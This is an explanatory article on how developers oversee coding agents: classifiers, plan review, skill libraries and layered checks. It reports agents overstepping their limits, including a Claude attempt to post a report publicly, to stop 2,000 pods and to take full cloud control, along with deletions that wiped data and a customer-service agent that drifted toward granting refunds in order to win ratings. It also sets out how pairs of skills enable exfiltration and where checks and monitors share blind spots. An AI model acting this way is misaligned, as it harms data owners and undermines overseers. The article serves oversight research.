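Anthropic says auto mode's classifier blocked three actions inside the company, the first of which was such a leak. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software, and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the entire cloud account, which is much the same fault as with PocketOS's token, except that the classifier caught it.

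Anthropic selected these examples to support its own product, and outsiders can't check them. They are still useful to consider alongside the accidents, because blocked actions seldom make the news. At Gusto, a software company, the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Some of these blocks may have prevented disasters and others may have been false alarms, but we can't tell how many of each there were from the percentage alone.

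This is one reason a handful of publicised accidents can't give a failure rate. A rate requires the number of accidents and the number of sessions in which one could have happened, and the public has neither. Suppose three accidents of a certain kind become public in a year. The total would be about 30 if one in ten such accidents becomes public, and about 3,000 if one in 1,000 does. Even with a perfect count of sessions, the rate would be uncertain by a factor of 100. The number of public accidents can also be too high, as the television story shows.

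The accidents that become public are also unusual. In all three cases here, the agent produced a quotable admission of guilt, which surely helped the story spread. An agent would not have made the news if it had deleted a file nobody missed, or if its user had restored everything from a backup in five minutes. All three agents also ran on Anthropic's models, but we can't conclude that those models are more dangerous than others without knowing how many people use each company's models for this kind of work.

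The accidents also cannot show how often a check works. If a check stops an action, there is no accident to report, so a collection of accidents contains only the cases in which every check failed or was missing. A classifier that blocks 99% of dangerous actions would look as useless in that collection as one that blocks none.

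## Where should limited human attention go?

No developer can examine everything an agent does, so someone has to choose what to check. Developers can read every line of code, approve the plan and check progress at milestones, or watch the agent and interrupt it. They can also check work only just before it becomes permanent, or let automatic checks decide and study a sample of the results later.

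### Reading every line

The best argument for reading everything is that developers are responsible for knowing how their code works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues decide how to fit systems together and rely on the developer to know exactly how the code works. Seeing the code pass its tests would not prepare the developer to answer an unexpected question about it in a meeting.

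The amount of code makes review difficult. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Corrections create more to review, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change something elsewhere.

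If developers read code as the agent wrote it, much of that reading would also be wasted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved version. Reading code just before it is merged into the shared project is therefore more efficient, but that is too late for a script that the agent runs a second after writing it.

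Reading the code also doesn't cover what the agent does while writing it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 respondents reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could easily be chance. The answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar command without a close look can be sensible. Still, a team shouldn't assume that its most careful code reader is also careful with permission prompts.

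### Plans and milestones

A plan is short, and a user can correct it before the agent has done any work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 others. It found that they controlled agents mainly by planning the work and checking the results. Two of the 13 had plans of 70 steps or more, but never let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time.

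Nine of the 13 also reviewed every change, and all nine were working in fields they knew. Three who were working outside their fields did not necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and whether the program worked. Developers may therefore read unfamiliar code the least. Those in the study may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

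Many developers want to check in at milestones. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a 48-person study in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way over a single check at the end.

How far apart the checkpoints should be depends, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), on the agent's accuracy and on the time that checking, correcting and redoing work takes. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose a check takes c minutes, each step has probability p of going wrong, and redoing a step takes r minutes. If the user checks every n steps, a mistake will on average come halfway through, so about n/2 steps will need redoing:

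```
cost per step     = c/n + p × r × n/2
cheapest interval:  n = √(2c / (p × r))
```

If a check takes two minutes, redoing a step takes one minute and 2% of steps go wrong, the user should check about every 14 steps. If only 0.5% go wrong, the interval doubles to 28. Cutting the agent's error rate by three-quarters therefore only halves the number of checks. The formula assumes that redoing the work repairs the mistake, which works for a badly designed web page but not for an emptied database.

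Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that they scrutinise plans more. That is probably right, but the two percentages don't establish it, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a plan contains 16 decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one:

```
chance of rejecting the plan = 1 − 0.97^16 = 39%
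```

A user who gave every decision the same attention could therefore produce both figures. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for an extra feature. The 39% shows that users often read plans closely enough to want something changed, but not how many bad plans they approve.

A better reason to spend time on plans is that users know things about the goal that the agent does not. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to identify who made each decision. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and roughly 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

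But a sound plan can lead to dangerous code. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work. In the September accident, a plan to rebuild the mirror would have been what the developer wanted, but the fault was in how the script handled junctions.

Others relied on passing tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when an AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they match what the user wanted. Reading the tests may still be quicker than reading the code.

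### Watching and interrupting

A user who watches an agent can catch a problem that no rule anticipated, without having to answer a question at every step. Users seem to shift towards watching as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's data from before auto mode became the default. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%.

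Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and experienced users let the agent run until something goes wrong. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's report, notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time. Some users may have changed the setting as they got to know the product. Users also have more occasion to interrupt an agent that runs without asking. And people who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session.

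In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely did this, perhaps because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

People intervene mostly to redirect the agent. The most common reasons in the survey were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the user requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. Watching the agent works for problems that develop over several minutes, but it could not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted with one request.

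Interrupting an agent doesn't always fix the problem, either. One developer in the interviews found that an agent seldom recovered after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

### Guarding the points where work becomes permanent

Most of what an agent does can be easily discarded until it reaches real customers or data. A person with little time can therefore ignore much of the work and focus on checking what enters the live system. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

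Ferris and Bonilla studied a platform that helped a healthcare practice with note-taking, scheduling and payroll. It is a good test of this approach because its operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have relied on reading the code. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

She described each feature she wanted, and approved or revised the agent's approach before it wrote any code. The change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had no access to the development conversation. Next it went to staging, a private copy of the platform where she could try it. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any of them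 the others' answers.

She also controlled what the agents carried over from one session to the next. At the start of each session, the main agent reread a rulebook, a list of unfinished work and a set of stored procedures. Agents could propose new lessons, but she decided which ones to keep.

This worked well for anything she could try herself, such as a scheduling page. But she could not tell by looking whether a backup was usable. The clearest failures were in hidden functions like this: the unreliable backup monitors, the audit that silently stopped, and the monitor that kept trying to repair a healthy job.

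Ferris and Bonilla derive four questions about a check from these failures: whether it observes the outcome itself or only a convenient substitute, whether there is evidence that it ran, whether missing results remain visible, and whether a wrong result could immediately trigger harmful action. The remedies are fairly simple. Restoring a backup on a spare machine would have shown whether the backup was usable, and an alarm for any missing audit report would have revealed that the audit had stopped. If the monitor had been limited to notifying the operator, its mistake would have wasted only a few minutes of her time.

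Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with 84 items from outside security guidance, including lists of common web risks and the US rules on health data. The checks covered 69 of the items (82%), although nobody had consulted this guidance when building them up. That is a respectable result for an untrained operator, but the models may have learned these public lists in training. An attacker also needs only one gap, and a check that nominally covers an item can still fail in practice, as the backup monitors did.

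This case involves one platform and one operator, with no comparison group, so it can't show that her method reduced the number of faults. But many other people are now in her position. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, 26% of sessions by people outside software occupations had a verified success, compared with 30% for people in software. A verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, and both could easily miss an unusable backup.

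### Automatic checks and samples

Anthropic argues for letting a classifier decide which commands to allow, because permission prompts require people to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Its classifier also blocked far more of the planted commands than the 1,053 testers did. When the classifier decides, people can concentrate on finished work. At the company Nuro, for example, research agents run overnight in auto mode and deliver pull requests for people to review in the morning.

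Hedwig, a prototype agent built by Shukla and colleagues, scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and uses the score to sort actions into three groups. A high score means the action can go ahead. In their demonstration, actions above 0.90 ran without notice, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but were listed for later inspection, and those below 0.20 made the agent stop and ask. The middle group is useful because it directs a person's attention to doubtful actions without holding up the work.

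Hedwig adjusts its scores according to what the user has approved and refused. If the user approves by habit, the system could learn to request approval less often for actions that nobody had properly examined. Shukla and colleagues tested it on invented approval histories, not with real users, so it is unclear how serious this problem would be.

The actions that run without a question still need somebody to look at a sample of them. How much a random sample reveals depends on how common the fault is:

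```
chance that 300 random actions include a faulty one:
1 in 100 faulty:     1 − 0.99^300   = 95%
1 in 10,000 faulty:  1 − 0.9999^300 = 3%
```

Random sampling works well for finding common faults but poorly for finding rare disasters. Reviewers should take more of the sample from risky actions, such as deletions and uploads, to find the rare disasters. Sampling also requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

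Studying a sample does little good unless it leads to a change. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes how developers turn what they learn from reviewing an agent's work into lasting instructions for later tasks. A dangerous action calls for a rule that blocks it rather than an instruction.

### A rule for dividing attention

Which of these approaches suits an action depends mostly on three quantities: the probability p that the action does harm, the size H of the harm, and the chance u of undoing it. Together they give the expected loss:

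```
expected loss = p × H × (1 − u)
```

A check that would catch a share d of the harmful cases saves d times the expected loss. It is worth making if that saving is more than the check costs.

Here are three actions the file-deletion agent might propose, with invented numbers and the harm measured in hours of work:

| Action | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Chance of undoing it | Expected loss |
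|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move old files to a holding folder and log each move | 10% | 20 hours | 95% | 0.1 hours |
| Permanently delete the files in the holding folder | 10% | 20 hours | 10% | 1.8 hours |
| Run the original script, which follows links | 5% | 1,000 hours | 50% | 25 hours |

Suppose a careful check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of harmful cases. Checking the move would save only about five minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead and leave the log for later review. Checking the permanent deletion would save almost an hour and a half, which justifies reading the list of files. Checking the original script would save 20 hours, even though it is the least likely of the three to do harm, so a user who checked only the actions that seemed likely to go wrong would miss it.

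Reducing the risk may be better still. If a reliable backup of the shared drive raises the chance of undoing the damage from 50% to 98%, the expected loss from the script falls from 25 hours to one. A sandbox that keeps the script out of the shared drive would remove that danger. Either measure takes some attention once and protects every later run, whereas a person would have to read each new script. The chance of undoing a leak is close to zero, so publishing a customer list should need approval even if a mistake is unlikely.

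The probability of harm is the hardest of the three to estimate, but an error in it affects the order of the actions less than it affects their exact losses. If the script were ten times less likely to do harm, its expected loss would be 2.5 hours, still more than the permanent deletion's. The rule treats a small chance of a huge loss like a large chance of a small one when the expected losses are equal, so a company that could not survive losing its database should give that risk more weight than the rule does.

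Existing systems use parts of this rule. Anthropic graded harm in flagged sessions from 0, for a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Hedwig accounts for the kind of change and how far its effects could spread, but not yet for whether the change is reversible.

Developers don't seem to divide their attention this way. Wu and colleagues asked how much freedom people gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause injury or other serious harm, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions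 need approval instead of leaving this to each person's habits.

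## What changes when the system keeps adding code it wrote itself?

Someone who approves an agent's action usually has to judge only that action. If the agent saves the code and reuses it, the approval also has to cover uses nobody had in mind. Suppose the function that deletes old files works well in a folder without links, and the agent saves it as a skill. In a later task, the agent could run it on a folder with a link to the shared drive.

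In the format many agents now use, a skill typically has a file called SKILL.md, which describes in plain language what the skill does and when to use it, along with scripts, templates and other resources (*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, 2026). Both people and agents write skills. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries that change as agents work, and on closely related subjects. Of these, 103 dated from the first five months of 2026.

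### The case for growth by readable code

Voyager, the Minecraft program, improved because its library of readable skills grew, while the numbers inside its model stayed the same. Leahy and Alfour call this kind of design a "Crystalline Learning System" because the system stores what it learns as separate pieces of code. People can measure how complicated each piece is, or write new ones by hand. Leahy and Alfour argue that developers could therefore extend a system "in a way that humans can understand and control" without needing a more powerful and more opaque model.

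Separate pieces are also easier to remove, since somebody can delete the file that contains a dangerous skill. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, note that developers can reverse a change to text but cannot precisely undo a change to a model's weights. Developers could restore a saved copy of the old model, but would then lose everything else it had learned since.

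However, the model still decides which skill to use and what to apply it to, and people can't predict those decisions just by reading the library. Many of today's skills are also mostly prose. A type checker can't check an instruction such as "tidy the folder if it looks full", and the model may not interpret it as its author intended.

One reader of the roadmap objected that developers often give up legibility (how easily people can understand a system) for capability. Leahy replied that a developer who did so would no longer be following the plan, but admitted that this was not a very interesting answer. Leahy mainly argued that choosing illegible systems is a political decision, so preventing it is a problem for governance, not engineering. The reader thought governance was a poor safeguard because the line between legible and illegible systems is fuzzy and the incentive to choose capability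 is huge.

The objection has held up well as a prediction. AI companies have added skill libraries but have also kept training more capable models. Leahy and Alfour's argument is still useful to anyone who can choose between the two approaches. A clinic that needs an agent for 50 routine tasks might reasonably prefer a modest model with 50 reviewed skills to a stronger model that improvises.

### Five coal ores, version two

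Leahy and Alfour do not think readable code is enough. Among the skills from one Voyager run they found sensible ones, such as "craftChest.js" and "mineCoalOre.js", but also "catchFiveFishSafely.js", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe.js" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js". The trouble is visible in the names. The kind of ore and the number of pieces should be inputs to one general function:

```javascript
mineFiveCoalOresV2(bot)         // only coal, only five
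mineOre(bot, "coal_ore", 5)     // any ore, any number
```

In the first style, each skill fixes the ore, the quantity and the pickaxe, so the agent needs a new skill to mine a different quantity, such as six pieces of coal. Covering five ores, ten quantities and four pickaxes would take 200 skills, and a mistake in one might be repeated in many of the others. Voyager's prompt already included an instruction to write reusable functions, so the instruction alone was not enough to prevent this duplication.

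Leahy and Alfour propose better type systems, debuggers that can step backwards through a run or follow several alternative runs, and eventually AI reviews and tests within strict limits. They also want to revive measures of complexity such as cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decisions in a function plus one. The deletion function has three decisions: whether any items remain, whether an item is a folder, and whether a file is old enough to delete. Its score is four, which is low even though the function can empty a shared drive.

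This measure helps a reviewer find functions too tangled to read. It probably wouldn't flag "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js" either, because the problem is that the library has many nearly identical skills, each of which may be simple. Leahy and Alfour say the old measures need improving. To detect this kind of duplication, a measure has to cover the whole library.

*SkillOps* (2026) presents a system for maintaining a library of skills. The paper uses the term "skill technical debt" for defects such as duplicate skills, missing checks and outdated code, which make the library less reliable even when they don't break any single skill. The system scores the library on usefulness, duplication, compatibility, risk of failure and missing checks, then merges, repairs or retires skills.

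In one experiment that Li cites, a model picked the right skill less often as its library grew: 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128, and 64% with 256. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped. In another study of 49 public skills for software engineering, 39 brought no improvement and three made results worse. Poor selection affects oversight as well as performance, because a reviewer who approves a skill for one purpose relies on the agent to use it for that purpose.

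### Why approving every skill does not approve the library

Two skills can be harmless separately and harmful together, so a reviewer would have to consider combinations. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills:

```
pairs among n skills = n × (n − 1) / 2
```

| Skills | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

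If each pair takes five minutes, a reviewer could check all the pairs among ten skills in less than four hours. The pairs among 100 skills would take about ten working weeks, and those among 1,000 about 20 years. Each new skill takes longer to check than the one before, since the 1,001st forms a pair with each of the first 1,000.

Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, but here is one that does:

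```python
def read_file(path):
    return open(path).read()

def post_update(text):
    requests.post(STATUS_PAGE, data=text)
```

The first skill reads a file and sends nothing anywhere. The second posts whatever text it receives to the company's public status page, and has no access to files. A reviewer could sensibly approve both. An agent with both skills can then publish everybody's pay in one line:

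```python
post_update(read_file("salaries.csv"))
```

A program could search for that line, but the agent doesn't have to write it. The agent might read the salary file early in a task, then draft an update an hour later and include a few of the figures because they seem relevant. The data would pass through the model, and no line of code would connect the two skills.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves as a general theorem that if a combination of two skills is safe, each skill is safe by itself, but two safe skills can make an unsafe combination. The proof compares the sequences of actions possible with each skill alone and with the pair. The pair can do everything either skill could do alone, so an unsafe skill would make the pair unsafe too. The pair can also do things neither could do alone, in this case "read, then send" and "send, then read". The leak is "read, then send", which no check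 of a single skill would have included.

### Risky pairs in a public registry

The theorem doesn't establish how common such pairs are. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for them among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. ClawHub scans for malicious skills but labels each skill separately.

They recorded which of eight capabilities each skill had: reading files, writing files, contacting the network, accepting connections from the network, reading environment settings, starting programs, using credentials, and reading information about the system. They then listed ten combinations of capabilities that an attacker could exploit. A program searched each skill's code and description for signs of each capability. It found 869 skills that each matched at least one of these combinations on its own. The other 651 passed,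 and they form 211,575 pairs.

The program flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two skills together had a forbidden combination. To estimate how many flags were justified, the researchers examined 20 flagged cases of each kind. Two models assessed the cases, and a person made the final decision.

| Forbidden combination | Capabilities needed | Pairs flagged | Real risks among 20 examined |
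|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, contact network | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment settings, contact network | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, contact network | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, contact network | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, contact network | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
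| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Contact network, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, contact network, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

(A pair can match several combinations, so the flagged pairs add up to more than 47,075.)

After weighting for how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of the flags were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The program made so many mistakes partly because it counted mentions in prose, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" could count as a sign that a skill uses credentials. One wrong label can produce many false flags, because a skill wrongly labelled as contacting the network forms a flagged pair with every skill in the pool that reads files.

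Wang and colleagues' best guess is that about 4% of pairs are truly risky. If so, someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have about two risky pairs. The estimate depends on the judgement of one person, who saw the models' assessments first. The scanner may also have missed capabilities, which would make the true figure higher.

A risky pair of skills does nothing until an agent uses it. The researchers gave three Claude models a pair of skills and asked them directly to download a script and run it. Haiku 4.5 tried to do both in all nine attempts, Opus 4.7 tried to download the script but not run it in eight of nine, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. The researchers then made the same request to six models from other companies, varying which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 attempts with the risky pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with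 no skills.

So the pair of skills did not make these models more willing to carry out a dangerous request. This is unsurprising, because a model that can write shell commands can propose a download without using a skill. The result is little evidence about accidents like the salary leak, in which nobody asks for anything dangerous and the agent combines two skills because that seems helpful. It also suggests that checking skills has limited use if the agent also has an unrestricted shell.

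### Reusing a tool in a new setting

A single skill can become dangerous when the agent uses it for a new task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 cases of two tasks each. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, which it stored. The second was similar but required more care.

In one case, the first task was to extract the files from an archive into a folder. In the second task, the archive might contain a file named "../etc/passwd", where the two dots mean "the folder above". A simple extraction tool uses that name as the file's path and writes the file outside the chosen folder, where it could overwrite something important. The tool meets the requirements of the first task, and nobody would notice the flaw until such an archive arrived.

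Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. This total consists of 34.5% in which the tool was flawed and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. A perfect review of every new tool would therefore have missed almost half of the unsafe cases.

Shao and colleagues also describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. A reviewer could have correctly approved the tool for its original purpose.

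The rates for individual models ranged from 56% to 76%, but each model had only 25 cases, so one case changes its rate by four points. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the eight models tested and had the lowest rate.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test in early 2026 on 11 newer models, several of which the leading companies have since replaced. The rates ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged about 43%. That is lower than the earlier average of 65.5%, but the two may not be comparable because Liu and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent reused its stored tool.

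Liu and colleagues report that every model scored zero before its agent could build up tools. This doesn't show that the library caused the harm, because an agent without stored tools can't reuse one and would score zero on their measure whatever it did. A fairer comparison would measure how often agents produce unsafe code when they write new code for the second task. Without that comparison, the experiments show that agents often reuse tools unsafely, but not that reuse is more dangerous than writing new code.

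Skills written in prose can change an agent's behaviour more broadly. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and write down the strategies it learned. In a standard test, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but 54.4% with its strategies in the prompt. A reviewer checking the strategies for dangerous advice might well have approved them all.

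The change can also be sudden. In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent kept a memory of past conversations and customer ratings. Its answers to a set of test questions stayed about equally safe for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. By round 60, its answers had become far less safe. A test at round 50 would have given no warning of this change.

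### Controls on admission

The obvious time to check a skill is when it enters the library, and testing new skills then makes the library more useful. In one system that Li describes, removing the model that checked proposed skills cut the success rate from 71.1% to 41.1%. In another, the agent did worse on the hardest web tasks with a library of skills it had not practised or verified than with no library.

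But these experiments measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they did harm. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for security flaws before storing it, but they did not test this.

Wang and colleagues propose a check for combinations when a user installs a skill:

```
before = all capabilities of the installed skills
after  = before + capabilities of the new skill
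respond if "after" completes a forbidden combination
           that "before" did not
```

The check blocks the most serious combinations and warns about the others. It takes less than a thousandth of a second because it considers the whole library at once instead of examining each pair. It was tested for speed, but not for whether it prevents harm. Once a user has accepted one skill that reads files and another that contacts the network, the library already has that combination, so the check will never warn about it again. A second, slower mode still lists each risky pair, but someone has to read the list.

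An admission check also has to cover every way into the library. Lin and colleagues attacked Hermes, an open-source agent designed to update itself, and found that its security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that went through the agent's own updates. Liu and colleagues report that OpenClaw agents can save what they learn in several forms, including notes, logs, changes to Python code, skill files and the file that holds their basic instructions. A check on skill files alone would miss most of these.

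### Permissions and re-checking

A skill can declare which files and websites it needs, and the harness or operating system can block everything else. This limits the damage from a flawed skill. Declarations aren't enough in the salary example, because `read_file` does need to read files and `post_update` does need network access.

One answer is to attach permissions to the data as well. Wang and colleagues point to a design in which every value carries a list of what the agent may do with it, and anything made from two values keeps only the permissions they share:

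```
salaries.csv           this computer
draft of the update    this computer, status page
text made from both    this computer
```

The harness would then refuse to post the combined text. But as with taint tracking, a cautious system would have to restrict everything the model writes after reading the salary file. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of control but did not test it. A simpler version would prompt the user before data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated skill that contacts the network.

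Rechecking a skill each time the agent reuses it would address the 31% of cases in which the agent used a sound tool badly. Shao and colleagues suggest having a second model judge whether the tool is safe for the new task, but they did not test this either.

Liu and colleagues tested a weaker measure, a reminder in the prompt to treat stored tools and downloaded code as possibly unsafe. Across ten models, it lowered the average rate of unsafe reuse from about 43% to 35%. The rate fell from 56% to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, stayed at 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rose from 40% to 52% for Kimi K2. The rise for Kimi K2 is a difference of three cases out of 25 and could be chance.

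The same reminder had a much larger effect on some models when the code came from outside. Without it, agents accepted projects containing hidden malicious code in 82% to 95% of cases. With it, the rate fell to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but seven of the ten models still accepted at least 60%. A reminder is easy to add and so still worth including, but its effect varies too much across models to rely on.

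### Provenance, retirement and rollback

Provenance is the record of where a skill came from. Version control records who changed a file and when, but Li argues that a library also needs to record which run led to the skill and which test justified admitting it. If a test later proves faulty, the team can find every skill admitted because of it. ASG-SI, a design in Li's survey, keeps records of this kind, but Li counts it as an example of how to build such a system, not as experimental evidence that the records help.

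The evidence for retiring skills is stronger. When the AutoRefine system ran without its regular merging and removal of skills, its library grew to several times its size, the share of skills in use fell from 71% to 8%, and the success rate on a travel-planning test fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. In SkillOps, the success rate on household tasks in a text-based simulation was 79.5% with maintenance and 71.9% without it. These results again measure performance, but a smaller library also gives a reviewer fewer skills and far fewer pairs of skills to check.

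Removing skills also carries risks. A skill for restoring backups may go unused for a year, so a rule that retires rarely used skills would delete it even though someone may still need it. Other skills may also call the removed skill. The library therefore needs a record of which skills depend on which, and dependent skills need retesting whenever a skill they call is changed or removed.

A system can also restore an earlier version of its library when a change goes wrong. Li describes a system called PSN that reorganises its skills and reverses the change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. This should catch a change that breaks a skill, but is much less likely to catch one that causes occasional faults. If a change made one run in ten fail, and PSN tried each of the three tasks once, all three would still succeed 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The check would also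 miss a change that sometimes deleted an unrelated file but left the tasks working.

Restoring the library also doesn't repair anything outside it. A team that withdraws the deletion function still has to search its traces for every run that used it and find out which files are missing.

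## How much confidence do the three checks justify together?

A company might read its agent's code before it runs, have a classifier screen the agent's commands, and search the traces afterwards. Each check misses some harm, but another may catch it. The combination is safer when the checks miss different things.

### Multiplying miss rates

If two checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply. For example, if code review misses 30% of dangerous faults and a classifier misses 10% of the actions those faults lead to, the two together miss 3%:

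```
0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03
```

Trace analysis doesn't belong in this calculation, because it comes after the harm.

Two checks are independent if the fact that one missed a fault has no bearing on whether the other will miss it. The experiment in which Anthropic compared testers with its classifier makes it possible to test this, because both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
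|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 1,053 commands, 110 (10.4%) got past both checks. If the checks had been independent, testers would have approved 86.4% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 100. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference if all the commands were different, but if the vendor used only a few commands many times over, one or two difficult ones could explain it.

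The testers caught so little that adding them to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Overlap matters more when both checks are good. Take two checks that each miss 10% of faults. Independent checks would together miss 1%. But if 5% of all faults are invisible to both, each check misses all of those and about 5.3% of the rest:

```
both miss = 5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3% = 5.3%
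```

That is more than five times the rate for independent checks. Adding a third check with the same blind spot would lower the miss rate only to about 5.0%, compared with 0.1% for three independent checks.

The general formula has a term for the overlap:

```
P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance
```

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one check to find tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if each check is good at finding what the other misses, and the pair then misses fewer faults than you would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates. This might be true of a type checker and an accountant, since the type checker catches every place where text is confused with numbers and the accountant notices when a formula uses the wrong tax year.

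False alarms also combine. If either of two independent checks can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, together they will block almost 10%. If a company keeps adding checks, its developers may switch some of them off.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each failed on one input in 1,000 and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

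*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is a classic test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same carefully corrected specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

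Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these mistakes. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary testing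 may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

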